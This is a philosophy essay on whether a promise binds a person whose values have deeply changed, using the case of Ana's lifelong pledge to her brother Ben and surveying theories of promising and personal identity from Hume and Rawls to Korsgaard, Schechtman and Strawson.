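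◊◊p → ◊p

Here ◊ means "it is permissible that", so the formula means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, that thing is already permissible. As a counterexample, a man may ask his neighbour for permission to ride her bicycle, and he may ride it once she agrees, but not without asking.

This shows that self-release is coherent, but not why a self-promise matters. Muñoz concedes that a duty someone can waive just by deciding to break it gives her no reason to do what it requires. It gives her a reason only against breaking it without waiving it, and she can waive it without losing anything. He compares this to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport when the friend would gladly release the driver from it.

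In *Binding Oneself*, the philosopher Janis Schaab thinks this concedes too much. The friend's willingness does not cancel the promise until the driver asks, so a driver who fails to turn up has broken it. He also argues that if a duty gave no reason to comply, nobody could be blamed for violating it. He imagines Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridiculed it, and then blames himself. If destroying the painting had also waived his duty to himself, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

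So giving in must be different from releasing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Allen Habib. In one, a drinker promises himself to go sober and then backslides, and it seems more natural to say that he broke his promise than that he cancelled it. In the other, a sales manager promises her team, herself included, $100 for the next week's top seller. It would be odd if the promise were genuine for everyone except her. Schaab gives an example of proper release, in which someone promises herself to save for a laptop and then learns that her salary is going up. Unlike the drinker, she has a good reason to drop the promise.

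According to Rosati, people might want to make promises to themselves because a person who makes one stakes her authority over herself to keep control of what she does. Kyle Fruh adds that releasing oneself from such a promise, even when that is easy, can reveal a lack of "moral fiber".

Two accounts that set stricter conditions for release fit these cases. In *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, Yuliya Kanygina contrasts a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought. On Kanygina's account, only the scientist has waived her duty not to harm herself. Schaab holds that people owe duties to themselves in a particular role. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot waive that duty because he wants to play video games, since that desire does not belong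 to his perspective as a philosopher.

Both accounts help against temptation but offer little to someone who wants to bind herself through a change of values. If Ana had promised only herself to support the school, her considered change of mind would pass Kanygina's test. On Schaab's account, she might have owed the payments to herself as a believer, and she no longer has a believer's perspective from which to waive them. But he also holds that a demand from one perspective binds another only if it can be justified from a moral standpoint both share. Ana at 25 would struggle to justify to Ana at 50 a duty to fund a school that the older Ana reasonably believes does harm.

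### Splitting the promisor from the promisee

Schofield thinks that a power to release oneself at will would leave no obligation. He compares a person with such a power to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. His solution is to separate the perspective that creates the duty from the perspective of the person who must keep it. Both perspectives belong to one person, not two, but each has its own interests and aims, so she can owe something to herself as she will be later. On this view, a young smoker cannot waive his duty to protect his future health, because only his older self could do that.

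This would give promises to oneself the two parties that they seem to lack, but Muñoz and Schaab identify several costs:

- **Ordinary trade-offs become suspect.** A patient who agrees to painful surgery next month, to prevent worse pain later, harms a future self who has not consented. Schofield replies that his view leaves open how demanding duties to oneself are. Schaab answers that they would have to be much weaker than duties to other people, and that Schofield must explain why.
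- **A choice can determine which later self exists.** Suppose someone plays video games and later regrets missing the deadline for a paper. If he had worked on the paper instead, he might have tired of it and stopped caring about the deadline. Playing did not damage an interest he would have had anyway.
- **Release always comes at the wrong time.** A future self can waive the duty only after the moment for keeping it has passed, and a past self would have had to waive it before it applied.

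Ana's promise to herself raises a further difficulty, because her past self both made and received it. On Parfit's view, losing her faith separates her from that self, so she may be unable to release herself from the promise. But if she has changed enough to lose the power of release, she has also changed enough to lose the obligation.

Schofield could avoid this result, since he thinks the same person exists throughout. Ana at 50 would still be the woman who promised, but she would no longer have the perspective she would need to cancel the promise. A promise she made to herself in private would then bind her more tightly than her promise to Ben, who can still release her.

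## What makes a promise binding, and what each theory says of a changed promisor

Ben has not released Ana from her promise, so whether she still owes him the money depends partly on why she owed it in the first place. Philosophers have traced the obligation to a useful social practice, to the expectation she raised in Ben, to a power she exercised, to something she and Ben did together, and to the resolve she expressed. On each account the obligation could survive her loss of faith, but for a different reason.

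### A useful practice

Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, imagines two farmers. One's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain by helping the other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. Hume thought people solved this problem by inventing a form of words. Someone who says "I promise" expresses a resolution and accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails. Self-interest is therefore the first reason to keep a promise. Moral disapproval of promise-breaking comes later, once people see how much everyone gains from the practice.

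The penalty falls on whoever other people recognise as the promisor. If Ana stops paying, her neighbours will be slower to trust her at 50, however little she resembles her younger self. But if they think that losing one's faith is a fair reason to stop, they will trust her as before, and she will have no selfish reason to pay. Alida Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* describes a more extreme case in which a traveller cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to repay them, and disappears. He never suffers the penalty, but he surely owes the money. Hume could answer that people would still disapprove of him.

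In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls grounds the duty to keep promises in the practice of promising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central rule of this practice is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. A rule alone creates no moral duty, so Rawls adds a principle of fairness. A person must do her part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used it to further her own interests. Someone who gains people's trust by promising and then breaks her word free-rides on those who keep theirs.

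Ana met Rawls's second condition at 25, when she used the practice of promising to get Ben to count on her. At 50 she still uses it, as when she takes out a mortgage. That gives her a reason to keep the promises she makes now, but it does not show that her promise to Ben is one of them.

The rules of the practice of promising might settle whether a promise binds someone who has changed. Rawls thought that these rules define what a promise is, much as the rules of baseball define a home run, so they could also define who has to keep it. If the practice had an extra rule excusing anyone whose values had changed for good, Ana would owe nothing. But nobody could then give a lifelong assurance, and Ben could not easily check whether a promisor had really changed or only wanted her money back. People designing a fair practice would probably reject such a broad exemption, though they might accept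 a narrower one for very young promisors.

T. M. Scanlon objected that theories of this kind identify the wrong victim of a broken promise. If Ana stops paying, she does almost no damage to the practice of promising, but Ben has a complaint that nobody else has. Scanlon also described two strangers from different societies whose hunting weapons have landed on each other's side of a river, and who promise an exchange without sharing any convention. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace answered the first objection with a mixed theory, in which the practice explains why Ana is obligated and Ben's betrayed trust explains why he is the one she wrongs.

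### Ben's expectation

Scanlon's own theory rests on what the promisor leads the promisee to expect. He calls his rule Principle F. With Ana and Ben put in the place of his letters, it has six conditions:

1. Ana voluntarily and intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will pay unless he agrees otherwise.
2. She knows that he wants to be sure of this.
3. She acts in order to make him sure, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
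4. Ben knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, Ana must pay unless she has a special justification or Ben consents to her stopping. Writing to tell him not to expect any more money does not release her, because Principle F requires her to pay or get his consent.

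The six conditions of Principle F describe Ana at 25, but in its conclusion her name refers to a woman of 50. The principle contains no further condition connecting the two.

The theory also has trouble when the promisee expects little. Suppose Ben thought from the start that his sister's faith would not last beyond 40. He never expected lifelong payment, so under Principle F her promise does not bind her. Scanlon accepts a similar result for a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him when he promises to repay a loan. Scanlon thinks the friend ought to repay, but for some other reason, such as gratitude.

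Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, argues against Scanlon with the story of Harold, who makes his friend Hedda promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident. He so overestimates how interesting his secret is that he is sure she will gossip, and he tells her so. Hedda surely still has to keep quiet. Shiffrin adds that if only trusted people could bind themselves, someone with a history of broken promises would have no way to show that she had reformed. Her examples are persuasive, and they matter for changed promisors. A brother would especially want a promise from a sister known for changing her convictions, but under Principle F she might be unable to give him one.

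Other theories in this family require more than expectation. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that a promise invites the promisee to rely on it, and that breaking it wrongs him only if he suffers some loss. On her view, much would depend on what Ben had done in the meantime, such as signing for a loan to mend the school roof because he was counting on Ana's money.

### A power that Ana used

Other philosophers hold that Ana created the obligation directly, by communicating that she was taking it on. They call this ability a normative power, a power to change what people owe each other by an act intended to do so. On this view, neither Ben's doubts about his sister nor the neighbours' opinions affect whether Ana is bound.

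Normative-power theorists disagree about why people have the power to bind themselves by promising. Joseph Raz thinks they have it because it is valuable to them, giving them more control over their lives and letting them cooperate. David Owens thinks people often want authority over what others do for its own sake. For example, a passenger whose friend has promised her a lift may require him to drive her, whether or not she thinks he will turn up. Shiffrin bases the power on close relationships, which she thinks people can conduct as equals only if they can bind themselves to each other. She compares promising to consent. A patient who lets a doctor examine her changes what the doctor may do just by agreeing, and people don't find this mysterious. Shiffrin thinks someone who could never share control of her body or home would be isolated.

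On Raz's account, the promise also gives Ana two kinds of reason: a reason to pay, and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on most of the considerations against paying. She is not permitted to stop because she would like a bigger kitchen, for example. But it is not obvious whether her own reasons for stopping are among those excluded. Protecting children from harm plausibly remains a reason she may act on. The fact that the money supports a faith she no longer holds looks more like a reason the promise was meant to rule out.

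Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, finds a weakness in this account. A promise can exclude Ana's later reasons only if the self who made it had authority over the self who has to keep it. Bagchi questions this authority, which people usually take for granted because Ana was binding only herself. An agent keeps forming reasons all her life, Bagchi argues, so her earlier reasons do not carry over unless she endorses them now.

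Bagchi assumes that the promisor is the same person throughout. She compares the question about Ana to asking whether a car returned by a garage attendant is in the condition the owner left it in, which is separate from whether it is the right car. She also uses the normative-power theorists' own reasoning against them. If people have the power to promise because it helps them shape their lives by their own values, then for the same reason they have an interest in revising commitments that no longer express those values. This argument does not apply to the duty not to injure others, because that duty never depended on being good for the agent.

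Even so, Bagchi does not conclude that a changed promisor is free of the promise. People who want room to change can promise less, and she calls a promise that someone comes to regret "an unforced error". This is a little hard on Ana, who valued constancy at 25 and did not want room to change. The woman of 50 has to live with that promise. Bagchi concedes that people can also change their minds about how much stability matters.

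Fried (2019), in *Contract as Promise*, calls it a fallacy to argue that because a promise expresses a free choice, it loses its force once the promisor stops choosing it. Every plan limits later choices, even a plan to walk across a room, and he sees no reason why joint plans should be different. He also treats a promise as an immediate transfer. On this view, Ben has owned a right to Ana's payments since the day she promised them, and she can't take it back, just as a donor who regrets a gift can't reclaim it.

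This is a good answer to someone who has merely changed her mind. For a change as deep as Ana's, it faces the difficulty raised by the young Russian's inheritance, since people can give away only what is theirs. The question in dispute is whether Ana's income at 50 was hers to give away at 25. Fried touches on it in a note that ties a person's identity to the continuity of her plans. He asks how much continuity identity requires and how abrupt the changes may be, and refers readers to Parfit.

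### Something Ana and Ben did together

Margaret Gilbert thinks that Ana and Ben made the commitment jointly. She holds that two people commit themselves together when each openly expresses readiness to do so and both know that this has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a promise, on her account, as a joint commitment to endorse, "as a body", a plan in which one of them does something. This joint commitment is not the sum of two personal ones. Each must then do what they can to carry out the plan.

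Ana's joint commitment with Ben bound her to him, not her personal commitment to the school, which ended when she lost her faith. They made the joint commitment together, so it seems that neither can end it alone. This differs slightly from the standard account, on which Ben can release Ana even if she objects. Suppose she were still devout and proud of her payments, and Ben told her to stop. On the standard account she would no longer owe him anything, but on a joint account she could refuse to end the commitment. The two accounts agree when Ana asks for release, because by asking she has already agreed to end the commitment, so only Ben still has to agree.

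She has the obligation at 50 only if she is still one of the two parties. If she counted as a new person, she could say that she had never expressed readiness to Ben. The answer might depend on how she behaved. If she lost her faith at 40 but kept paying for ten years without telling Ben, he could reasonably take the payments as a new expression of readiness from the woman she had become.

### A resolve expressed to someone else

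Liberman looks for something that every promise has in common, and finds it in the state of mind that a promise expresses. This can't be a desire, because people sincerely promise to attend meetings they would rather skip. An ordinary intention is too weak. Someone who says that she promises to come to a friend's show but may change her plans if she gets a better offer has not really promised. Liberman concludes that a promise expresses a resolution, which is an intention firm enough to withstand temptation, laziness and better offers. Her argument has three premises:

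- To promise is to express a resolution that is conditional on the promisee's acceptance.
- Such a resolution commits the person who makes it, rationally and morally, other things being equal.
- Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as that state requires, even if she is not really in it.

A promise obliges its maker even if she never meant to keep it. Similarly, a student who apologises for using his phone in class, only to protect his grade, has still committed himself to putting it away. Hume agreed that promises express resolutions, but he denied that a resolution alone could oblige anyone and thought that the obligation also depended on convention.

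Liberman uses an example about a lawn to explain why the duty is owed to a particular person. A woman tells her elderly neighbour that she has resolved to mow his lawn, but only while he remains in favour of the plan. This lets him decide whether the plan stands. If she drops it while he still wants it done, he may resent her, even if she warned him in time. His landscaper, who overheard, has no such complaint if she warned him. Liberman claims that this source of obligation is fairly weak. If a passenger on a delayed plane promises the stranger beside him that he will write a bad review of the airline, he ought to write it, but it is no great wrong if he does not. In most promises, harm, fairness and trust strengthen the obligation.

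Ana's change of values causes more trouble for this theory than for the others. Liberman argues that dropping a resolution for no good reason is irrational because it undermines one's own long-term goals. In her example, someone resolves to try Thai food to broaden her tastes, then goes for pizza out of habit. But someone who discovers that Thai dishes often contain things she is allergic to may sensibly give up the resolution. Ana's long-term goals no longer include supporting the school, so paying would now undermine them. If a promisor's duties come from the norms on resolutions, Ana's considered change of values may be a good enough reason to give up the resolution, and her promise may then no longer bind her.

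The lawn example suggests the reply that Ana gave Ben control over her plan and can't revise it without him. That may be right, but then the obligation survives because of Ben's role in the arrangement, and the rational norms on Ana's resolve no longer help explain it.

### Why the later Ana owes it

These theories all explain why the promisor owes Ben something, and mostly assume that Ana at 50 is the promisor. In a passage that Bagchi quotes, Fried says explicitly that the morality of promising assumes that people persist over time, so nobody can disown an earlier choice as though a stranger had made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke also held that identity is what makes someone responsible for past actions.

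The assumption is true, since reductionists agree that Ana is the same person. But Parfit accepts this in his scaling argument and denies that it is enough, and Bagchi also accepts it in her argument about authority. Something more is needed to explain why the debt is still Ana's and still has its full weight.

**Ana is the same human being.** Courts normally reason this way. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) notes that they treat the person who signed an agreement and the person they hold to it as one, despite the passage of time or a change of mind. It criticises some recent decisions for siding with the later self without giving a reason. Ana cared as much about giving at 25 as she does about not giving at 50, so neither the strength of her wishes nor the fact that she holds the later ones now shows which should win. The earlier choice prevails because only it gave another person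 a claim. The courts' rule that she is the same human being still needs a justification.

One argument for holding Ana to her promise is that she inherits her younger self's benefits, so she should inherit the burdens too. The principle that whoever takes a bargain's benefits takes on its debts does not cover this promise, because Ben gave Ana nothing in exchange. A broader version might, and it would suit Rawls, whose principle of fairness depends on accepting benefits. Ana at 50 lives on her younger self's savings and relies on a pension that an employer promised her long ago, and it would be odd to claim these and disown her younger self's debts. A follower of Parfit could reply that an employer can promise a pension to someone's later selves, whereas nobody can bind her own later selves, so later selves inherit benefits but not burdens. That reply is suspiciously convenient for Ana, though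 the savings and pension came from other dealings and not from her promise to Ben.

**The younger Ana was responsible for the successor she shaped.** At 25 Ana had a good deal of influence over who she would become. She might have promised Ben that she would become someone who kept paying, much as a mother might promise a neighbour that her son will clear the snow. The younger Ana would then have a duty to take care over how she changed, and not merely to avoid sabotaging the payments. But the son owes the neighbour nothing merely because his mother promised, and the same is true of the older Ana and Ben. If the younger Ana took reasonable care and lost her faith anyway, nobody has failed in a duty, and the promise gave Ben much less than he thought.

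**Ben was entitled to rely on the person he could see.** His sister had one name and one face, and she spoke as though she would be there for the rest of her life. Bagchi observes that a change of mind looks sudden from outside because others cannot see the reasons building up. Several theorists already disregard what the promisee cannot see when a promise is made. Hume held that a man's word binds him even if he secretly withholds his intention, and Liberman argues that promisees cannot read minds and must be able to take a promise at face value. This reasoning extends easily to later changes, so that Ben need not keep track of his sister's inner development either.

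This last answer is the most convincing, because it rests on Ben's position and would hold even if Parfit were right that identity is shallow. It also gives a reason for the rule about human beings, since the human being is what Ben can recognise. The answer is weaker once Ana tells Ben that she has changed, because he is then no longer relying on her promise in ignorance. His strongest claim may then be for what he had already done in reliance on it.

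### Lapse, override and excuse

People who say Ana may stop paying can mean three different things. Suppose Ben did sign for the loan to repair the school roof, counting on her money.

A promise **lapses** when no obligation is left. This happens if Ben releases her, or if she promised to pay only until the school closed and it has closed. She then does nothing wrong by stopping and owes no apology. If her change of values made the promise lapse, Ben would have no claim under it. He might still have some claim about the loan, since Bagchi argues that people have a separate duty not to harm others by making and breaking promises.

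A promise is **overridden** when the obligation remains but something else outweighs it. Ana might be right to stop paying because the school is harming its pupils, and still owe Ben notice, an apology, and perhaps help with the loan until he can make other arrangements. If a new head stopped the harm, Ana would have to start paying again, whereas a lapsed promise does not become binding again.

An **excuse by changed circumstances** applies when an event prevents performance or defeats its purpose. The school might burn down, or Ana might lose her income through illness. Rawls's rule of promising allows for such cases, and the legal doctrine of impracticability covers events the parties could not foresee. A loss of faith fits badly here because it changes Ana, not the world around her, and anyone who makes a lifelong promise at 25 can foresee that they may change.

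The legal philosopher Dori Kimel argues that promisees in close relationships often have a duty to release a promisor from a promise that has become very burdensome. Bagchi replies that this duty applies only when the promisee can see an objective reason for release, and that a change in the promisor alone is not such a reason. So Ben probably ought to release his sister if he can see for himself that the school does harm, but he may be within his rights to refuse if only her faith has changed.

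Liberman notes that philosophers widely accept that weightier obligations can override a promise, so on any of these theories serious harm to the pupils could justify Ana in stopping. The theories differ over whether her loss of faith alone would justify it if Ben refuses to release her.

| Theory | What must be true of Ana at 50 | Does her loss of faith end the obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | She counts as the promisor under the rules of a just practice | No, unless a just practice would exempt people whose values have changed |
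| Assurance | She is the person who led Ben to expect the money | No, provided that Ben did expect it |
| Normative power | Her younger self had authority over her present choices | No if she had that authority; otherwise the promise lapses |
| Joint commitment | She is still one of the two parties | No; she and Ben would have to end it together |
| Resolve | Her old resolution still commits her, though her goals have changed | Possibly; if not, what remains may be weak |

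## Accounts on which keeping commitments helps make someone one person over time

Every theory of promising requires Ana at 50 to be the person who made the promise at 25, and Parfit agrees that she is. He denies only that this matters as much as people think once the connections to her younger self have weakened. Several philosophers reply that making and keeping commitments is part of what turns a human being into one person over time, rather than something a lasting self does once it already exists. If they are right, Ana partly creates the connections between herself at 25 and at 50, so their weakness looks less like an excuse for breaking her promise.

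### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

The best-known version comes from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she supposes for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes Ana the same subject of experience from one year to the next. She argues that Ana still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent.

Korsgaard first asks what makes Ana one person at a single moment, when she may be tired, hungry, fond of her brother and annoyed with him all at once. Her answer has two parts, neither of which requires Ana to have a soul. The simpler part is that Ana has only one body to act with. Korsgaard mentions a patient whose hands worked against each other after surgeons separated his brain hemispheres, one trying to hug his wife while the other fended her off. If the two halves of a brain kept sending the limbs contradictory signals,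 neither half would get anything done. The other part is how choosing feels from the inside. When Ana deliberates, she thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses among them, rather than waiting to see which desire wins. To choose, she has to identify with some principle or way of choosing.

Korsgaard then extends the argument, holding that the kinds of things people choose to do unify them as agents over time. Careers, friendships and families take years, and much of what Ana does on a given day makes sense only as part of something longer. A lasting body is not enough, because it could house a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person.

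On Korsgaard's account, a person gets her reasons from identifying with something, such as being a believer or a sister, and those roles carry her into the future. To be what she is now, Ana at 25 has to identify with what she will be. Korsgaard therefore withdraws her own picture of a person as a succession of agents who share a body and have to cooperate, because it assumes that the present agent already has reasons that do not depend on the later ones. *The Politics of the Self* imagines creatures without this identification, called Super-Anchorites, whose momentary parts take no interest in one another, so that one might want tea but have no reason to put the kettle on.

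This is a good argument against a momentary self, but Parfit's "present self" could last ten or fifteen years, long enough to carry out ordinary actions. Korsgaard's reply therefore has to rest on longer projects. Ana had one at 25, since she meant to support the school for life, so she had reason to see the woman of 50 as herself. It is less clear that Ana at 50 has reason to see the 25-year-old as herself. She must identify with some plan reaching into her sixties and seventies, but Korsgaard's argument about the need to act doesn't require it to be the plan she had at 25.

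Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a state helps a little here. She prefers it to Parfit's comparison to a nation. A state, on her account, exists once citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and making decisions together. It can change its policies completely by its own procedures and still owe its creditors. Even a revolution does not obviously cancel the debts. After the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' foreign loans in 1918, the lenders kept claiming repayment.

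### Changes a person makes and changes that happen to her

Korsgaard also disputes how Parfit counts psychological connections. He treats a belief that merely continues to exist as a connection like any other, whereas she gives more weight to "authorial" connections, meaning roughly the beliefs and desires that a person has arrived at or endorsed for herself. On this view, someone can change drastically and remain the same person, provided the change results from her own actions or from "reactions for which she is responsible". The continuity Korsgaard cares about may be lost if a surgeon alters a patient's character without her consent, but it may survive if the patient asks for the operation in order to overcome her cowardice.

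This separates the Ana whom captors brainwashed from the Ana who reasoned her way out of her faith, though the scaling rule excused both equally. On Korsgaard's view, only the brainwashed Ana can say that the change has cut her off from the woman who promised. The other Ana is the author of her unbelief, so she can't use it to argue that somebody else owes the money. The phrase about reactions also covers a person who foresaw a change without aiming at it, as Ana may have done when she chose her books and friends.

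Many real changes fall between those a person authors and those imposed on her, as in brainwashing. Korsgaard raises the hard case of someone who changes drastically after a tragedy, but does not resolve it. If Ana's faith had collapsed when her child died, it would be odd to say she authored the change, and just as odd to equate it with brainwashing.

The emphasis on authorship also has an awkward consequence for Ben. Korsgaard regards beliefs that people acquired in childhood and never examined as less truly their own, and quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that most people never ask what they prefer. Ana's parents founded the school, and if she had never questioned their religion at 25, then on this view her unbelief at 50 is more her own than the faith from which she promised. (Some defenders of Ulysses contracts instead appeal to authenticity to support the earlier decision.) Still,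 Ana made the promise herself, so she remains its author even if she inherited the motive.

### A life as a story

An amnesiac and a confused adolescent may both ask "Who am I?" but mean different things. The amnesiac wants to know which person in the records she is, while the adolescent wants to know which values and desires are really hers. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that philosophers have concentrated on the amnesiac's question, which she calls the reidentification question, and neglected the adolescent's, the characterization question. She thinks responsibility, compensation, survival and concern for oneself depend on the answer to the characterization question.

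Her answer is that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as stories. This does not mean writing memoirs. A person does it, as Metapsychology's *The Constitution of Selves*, a review of the book, explains, by organising her experience "according to an implicit narrative". Not every story will do, and Schechtman sets two constraints:

- **Articulation.** The person must be able to explain, when it is appropriate to ask, why she does what she does and believes what she believes.
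- **Reality.** Her story must fit the basic facts. Someone who says that he commanded the French army at Waterloo does not become Napoleon by believing it.

Ana's loss of faith can satisfy both. People have long told their life stories around a conversion, and Augustine's *Confessions* is coherent even though he is a sinner in the early books and a bishop by the end. Ana can say what she believed at 25, why she promised, what she later saw in the classrooms, and why she no longer believes. The reality constraint rules out her saying that she never promised, or that Ben always knew it was only a gesture. She can therefore disown the faith without any failure of unity, as long as she doesn't pretend that the promise never happened.

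This settles less than Ben might hope, because Schechtman's constraints require Ana to account for the promise but don't tell her what to do about it. "She lost her faith and kept paying because she had given her word" and "She lost her faith and stopped" are both coherent stories. Schechtman also allows that parts of a life which a person cannot make sense of belong to her to a lesser degree. If Ana found her devout years baffling, the promise would be less hers than if she remembered those years with understanding, so she would benefit from not trying to understand them. Matsumura nevertheless takes up a narrative view of identity when he discusses how contract law should treat people who have changed.

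Mackenzie (2010) objects that the constraints are too restrictive for people whose illness has broken up their experience. This objection would matter more for someone with dementia than for Ana.

### Constancy without sameness

Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher who also developed a narrative account, gives promising a larger role than Schechtman does. He distinguishes two ways in which a person can last through time. The first, which he calls *idem* (Latin for "the same"), is sameness of character, including things like a person's birthplace, genetic code and settled habits. Character can still change as habits slowly build up. The second, which he calls *ipse* ("self"), is the constancy of someone who keeps her word.

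The two come together in a question from Ricoeur's *Oneself as Another*: "Who am I, so inconstant, that notwithstanding you count on me?" Jakubowski (2020), whose title is this question, emphasizes the word "notwithstanding". A person's changeable nature threatens her reliability, but she can still be reliable, and her life story links her changes to her reliability. Even someone who says "I am nothing", like the hero of Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*, still has a life story he can tell.

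Ricoeur's view is nearly the opposite of Parfit's. Parfit thinks Ana's change of character weakens her promise, whereas Ricoeur thinks the purpose of a promise becomes clear only when character has changed. If Ana were still devout, she would have paid even without the promise. If she no longer believes but pays because Ben is counting on her, she shows a constancy that does not depend on her tastes or convictions.

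Ana does not necessarily lose herself if she stops paying. She may still keep her commitments to her mortgage, job, friends and perhaps a marriage. How she stops also matters. Ben can still count on her to answer to him if she tells him, asks him to release her and offers to help with the loan he took out for the roof, but not if she lets the payments lapse and changes her number.

### Plans and self-understanding

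Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, reaches a similar idea without relying on Kant or stories. He describes human beings as planning agents who settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. They do not constantly reconsider these plans, because doing so would make it impossible to coordinate with other people or with themselves. Plans produce the links that make up psychological continuity on Parfit's account, such as an intention formed at one time and carried out at another. If Ana paid the school monthly, then by 50 she had carried out her old intention three hundred times.

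Connectedness therefore depends partly on whether people keep their commitments. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of Ana's original 100 connections survive, and that five of these are her intention to pay and the habits that go with it. If she gives up paying, 25 remain. Under a proportional rule, breaking the promise would reduce its weight from 30 to 25, so the rule would partly excuse Ana for breaking the promise because she broke it.

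Bratman's work on when planners should drop their plans includes what he calls a no-regret condition. Roughly, a person has reason to stick to a plan despite temptation if, when the plan is over, she would be glad she had stuck to it and would regret having given it up. A smoker who is trying to quit easily meets this condition during a craving. Ana's case is harder because at 75 she might both regret the money she gave the school and be glad she had kept faith with her brother.

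Edward Hinchman thinks the condition needs recasting. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he argues that a person who commits herself aims to make sense to a later self who looks back on both the self who committed and the self who acted, rather than to agree with the self who will act. Committing oneself is therefore a matter of trusting oneself. In Ana's case, the judge would be Ana at some point after 50, rather than at 25 or 50.

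David Velleman, another philosopher of action, points out in *Self to Self* (2020) that a person's picture of herself is partly self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks of himself as shy, or as aspiring to cure cancer, may become so partly because he thinks it. Likewise, Ana is more likely to keep her word if she thinks of herself as someone who does. After she loses her faith, that part of her self-image clashes with her view that she is not someone who funds harmful schools. She can revise either, and Velleman's remarks about integrity require only that the result be consistent.

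If the clash became bad enough, Ana might say that she no longer knew who she was. Velleman calls this an identity crisis and insists that it casts no doubt on whether she is still the same person. He thinks philosophers often confuse the qualities essential to someone's sense of who she is with whatever makes her one person through time. On his view, Ana's past selves are the past people whose experiences she can remember from the inside. If she remembers promising Ben, she remembers it through the eyes of the woman who spoke, which is enough to make that woman her past self, however foreign the woman's beliefs now seem. He also denies that any single thing called "the self" both lasts through time and has integrity. Failing to live up to a commitment may therefore damage Ana's integrity without making her any less the promisor, which is a reason for caution about the other accounts.

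### People who do not live their lives as stories

Galen Strawson criticized the narrative accounts in "Against Narrativity" (2004). He rejected both the psychological claim that people experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they ought to in order to live well. Some people are "Diachronic", meaning they naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the past and will exist in the future. Others, including Strawson, are "Episodic". They know they are the same human beings who did certain things years ago, but they do not feel that their present self was there. He also worried that storytelling tempts people to revise and invent.

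Mackenzie replies with the case of Elyn Saks, a law professor who has written about living with schizophrenia. When illness destroys the ability to connect one's experiences, the person suffers and loses agency, and in Mackenzie's view this is what truly episodic experience is like. The case shows that losing the ability is terrible, but not that Strawson has lost it. He wrote books and held academic posts, and a man can plan a career while feeling little kinship with his younger self. If "implicit narrative" means only the ability to connect what one did with what one is doing now, Strawson surely has one. The narrative thesis is then hard to deny, but also much weaker.

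If Ana is Episodic, she knows that she promised Ben but does not feel that she was there. Nobody would think that Ben has a weaker claim on her than on a sister who made the same promise and keeps diaries. So feeling that her life is a story cannot be what makes the promise hers. Korsgaard's and Bratman's accounts do not require that feeling, because an Episodic person has to act and plan like everyone else.

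Another difficulty with treating a life as a story is that a life in progress has no ending yet. Camp observes in *Stories and Selves* (2024) that an event in a story takes its meaning from what it contributes to the ending. Ana's promise may look like a young woman's mistake if she dies an unbeliever, but her refusal to pay will look like a lapse if she returns to the faith at 70. Ben's roof loan is due this month, so the question of whether she should pay has to be settled before anyone knows how her life ends.

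### The circularity objection

In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler objected to Locke's theory of identity, arguing that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory may show Ana that an experience was hers but cannot make it hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later Lockeans replied by defining "quasi-memory", a wider relation that does not assume that the person remembering had the experience.

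A parallel objection applies to commitments. A promise obliges only the person who made it, so Ana must already be the promisor for the obligation to be hers. If keeping the promise is supposed to make her the same person, the account assumes what it sets out to explain. Cushing (2017) makes a similar objection to Schechtman in *Self made*, citing Susan Wolf's view that literal self-creation is impossible. Korsgaard herself discusses "the paradox of self-constitution" in her 2009 book, *Self-constitution*.

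In *The Identity of the Self over Time is Normative*, David Thompson claims that a present self is the same as an earlier one only in so far as the earlier one's promise obliges it. He accepts that his account must not presuppose identity, so he appeals to social convention. He imagines programming a computer to display "I promise to check your e-mail every five minutes tomorrow." Even if the computer remembers the sentence and checks the e-mail, it has not kept a promise, because causation and memory are not enough. On his account, the convention makes an act the keeping of a promise, much as the practice of exchange makes a metal disc into money. A small child who says "I promise" wakes up the next day with no sense of obligation, and becomes a lasting self by learning to live under the convention.

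This avoids the circle only if the convention can identify who owes what without referring to selves, which it can do by attaching the obligation to the human being who spoke. But that human being was there all along, so Ben can identify who owes him without a theory of selves. Being bound by an earlier promise also isn't enough to make someone the same person as the promiser, since an executor has to pay a dead woman's debts without being her.

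The better reply is to give up the claim that commitment creates a person from nothing. A child has a body, habits and a mother who knows his name before he can commit himself to anything, just as citizens live on a territory before they form a state. Human beings who already exist then make themselves more unified, starting with small commitments. Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of course notes, suggests that Korsgaard's practical standpoint already relies on some theoretical facts about who persists. That seems right, and she can admit it, because her argument makes the lasting human body the basic unit of action, at least with present technology. Her argument does require that those facts do not settle how Ana should regard her past and future.

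### Bad commitments, and what Ana owes Ben

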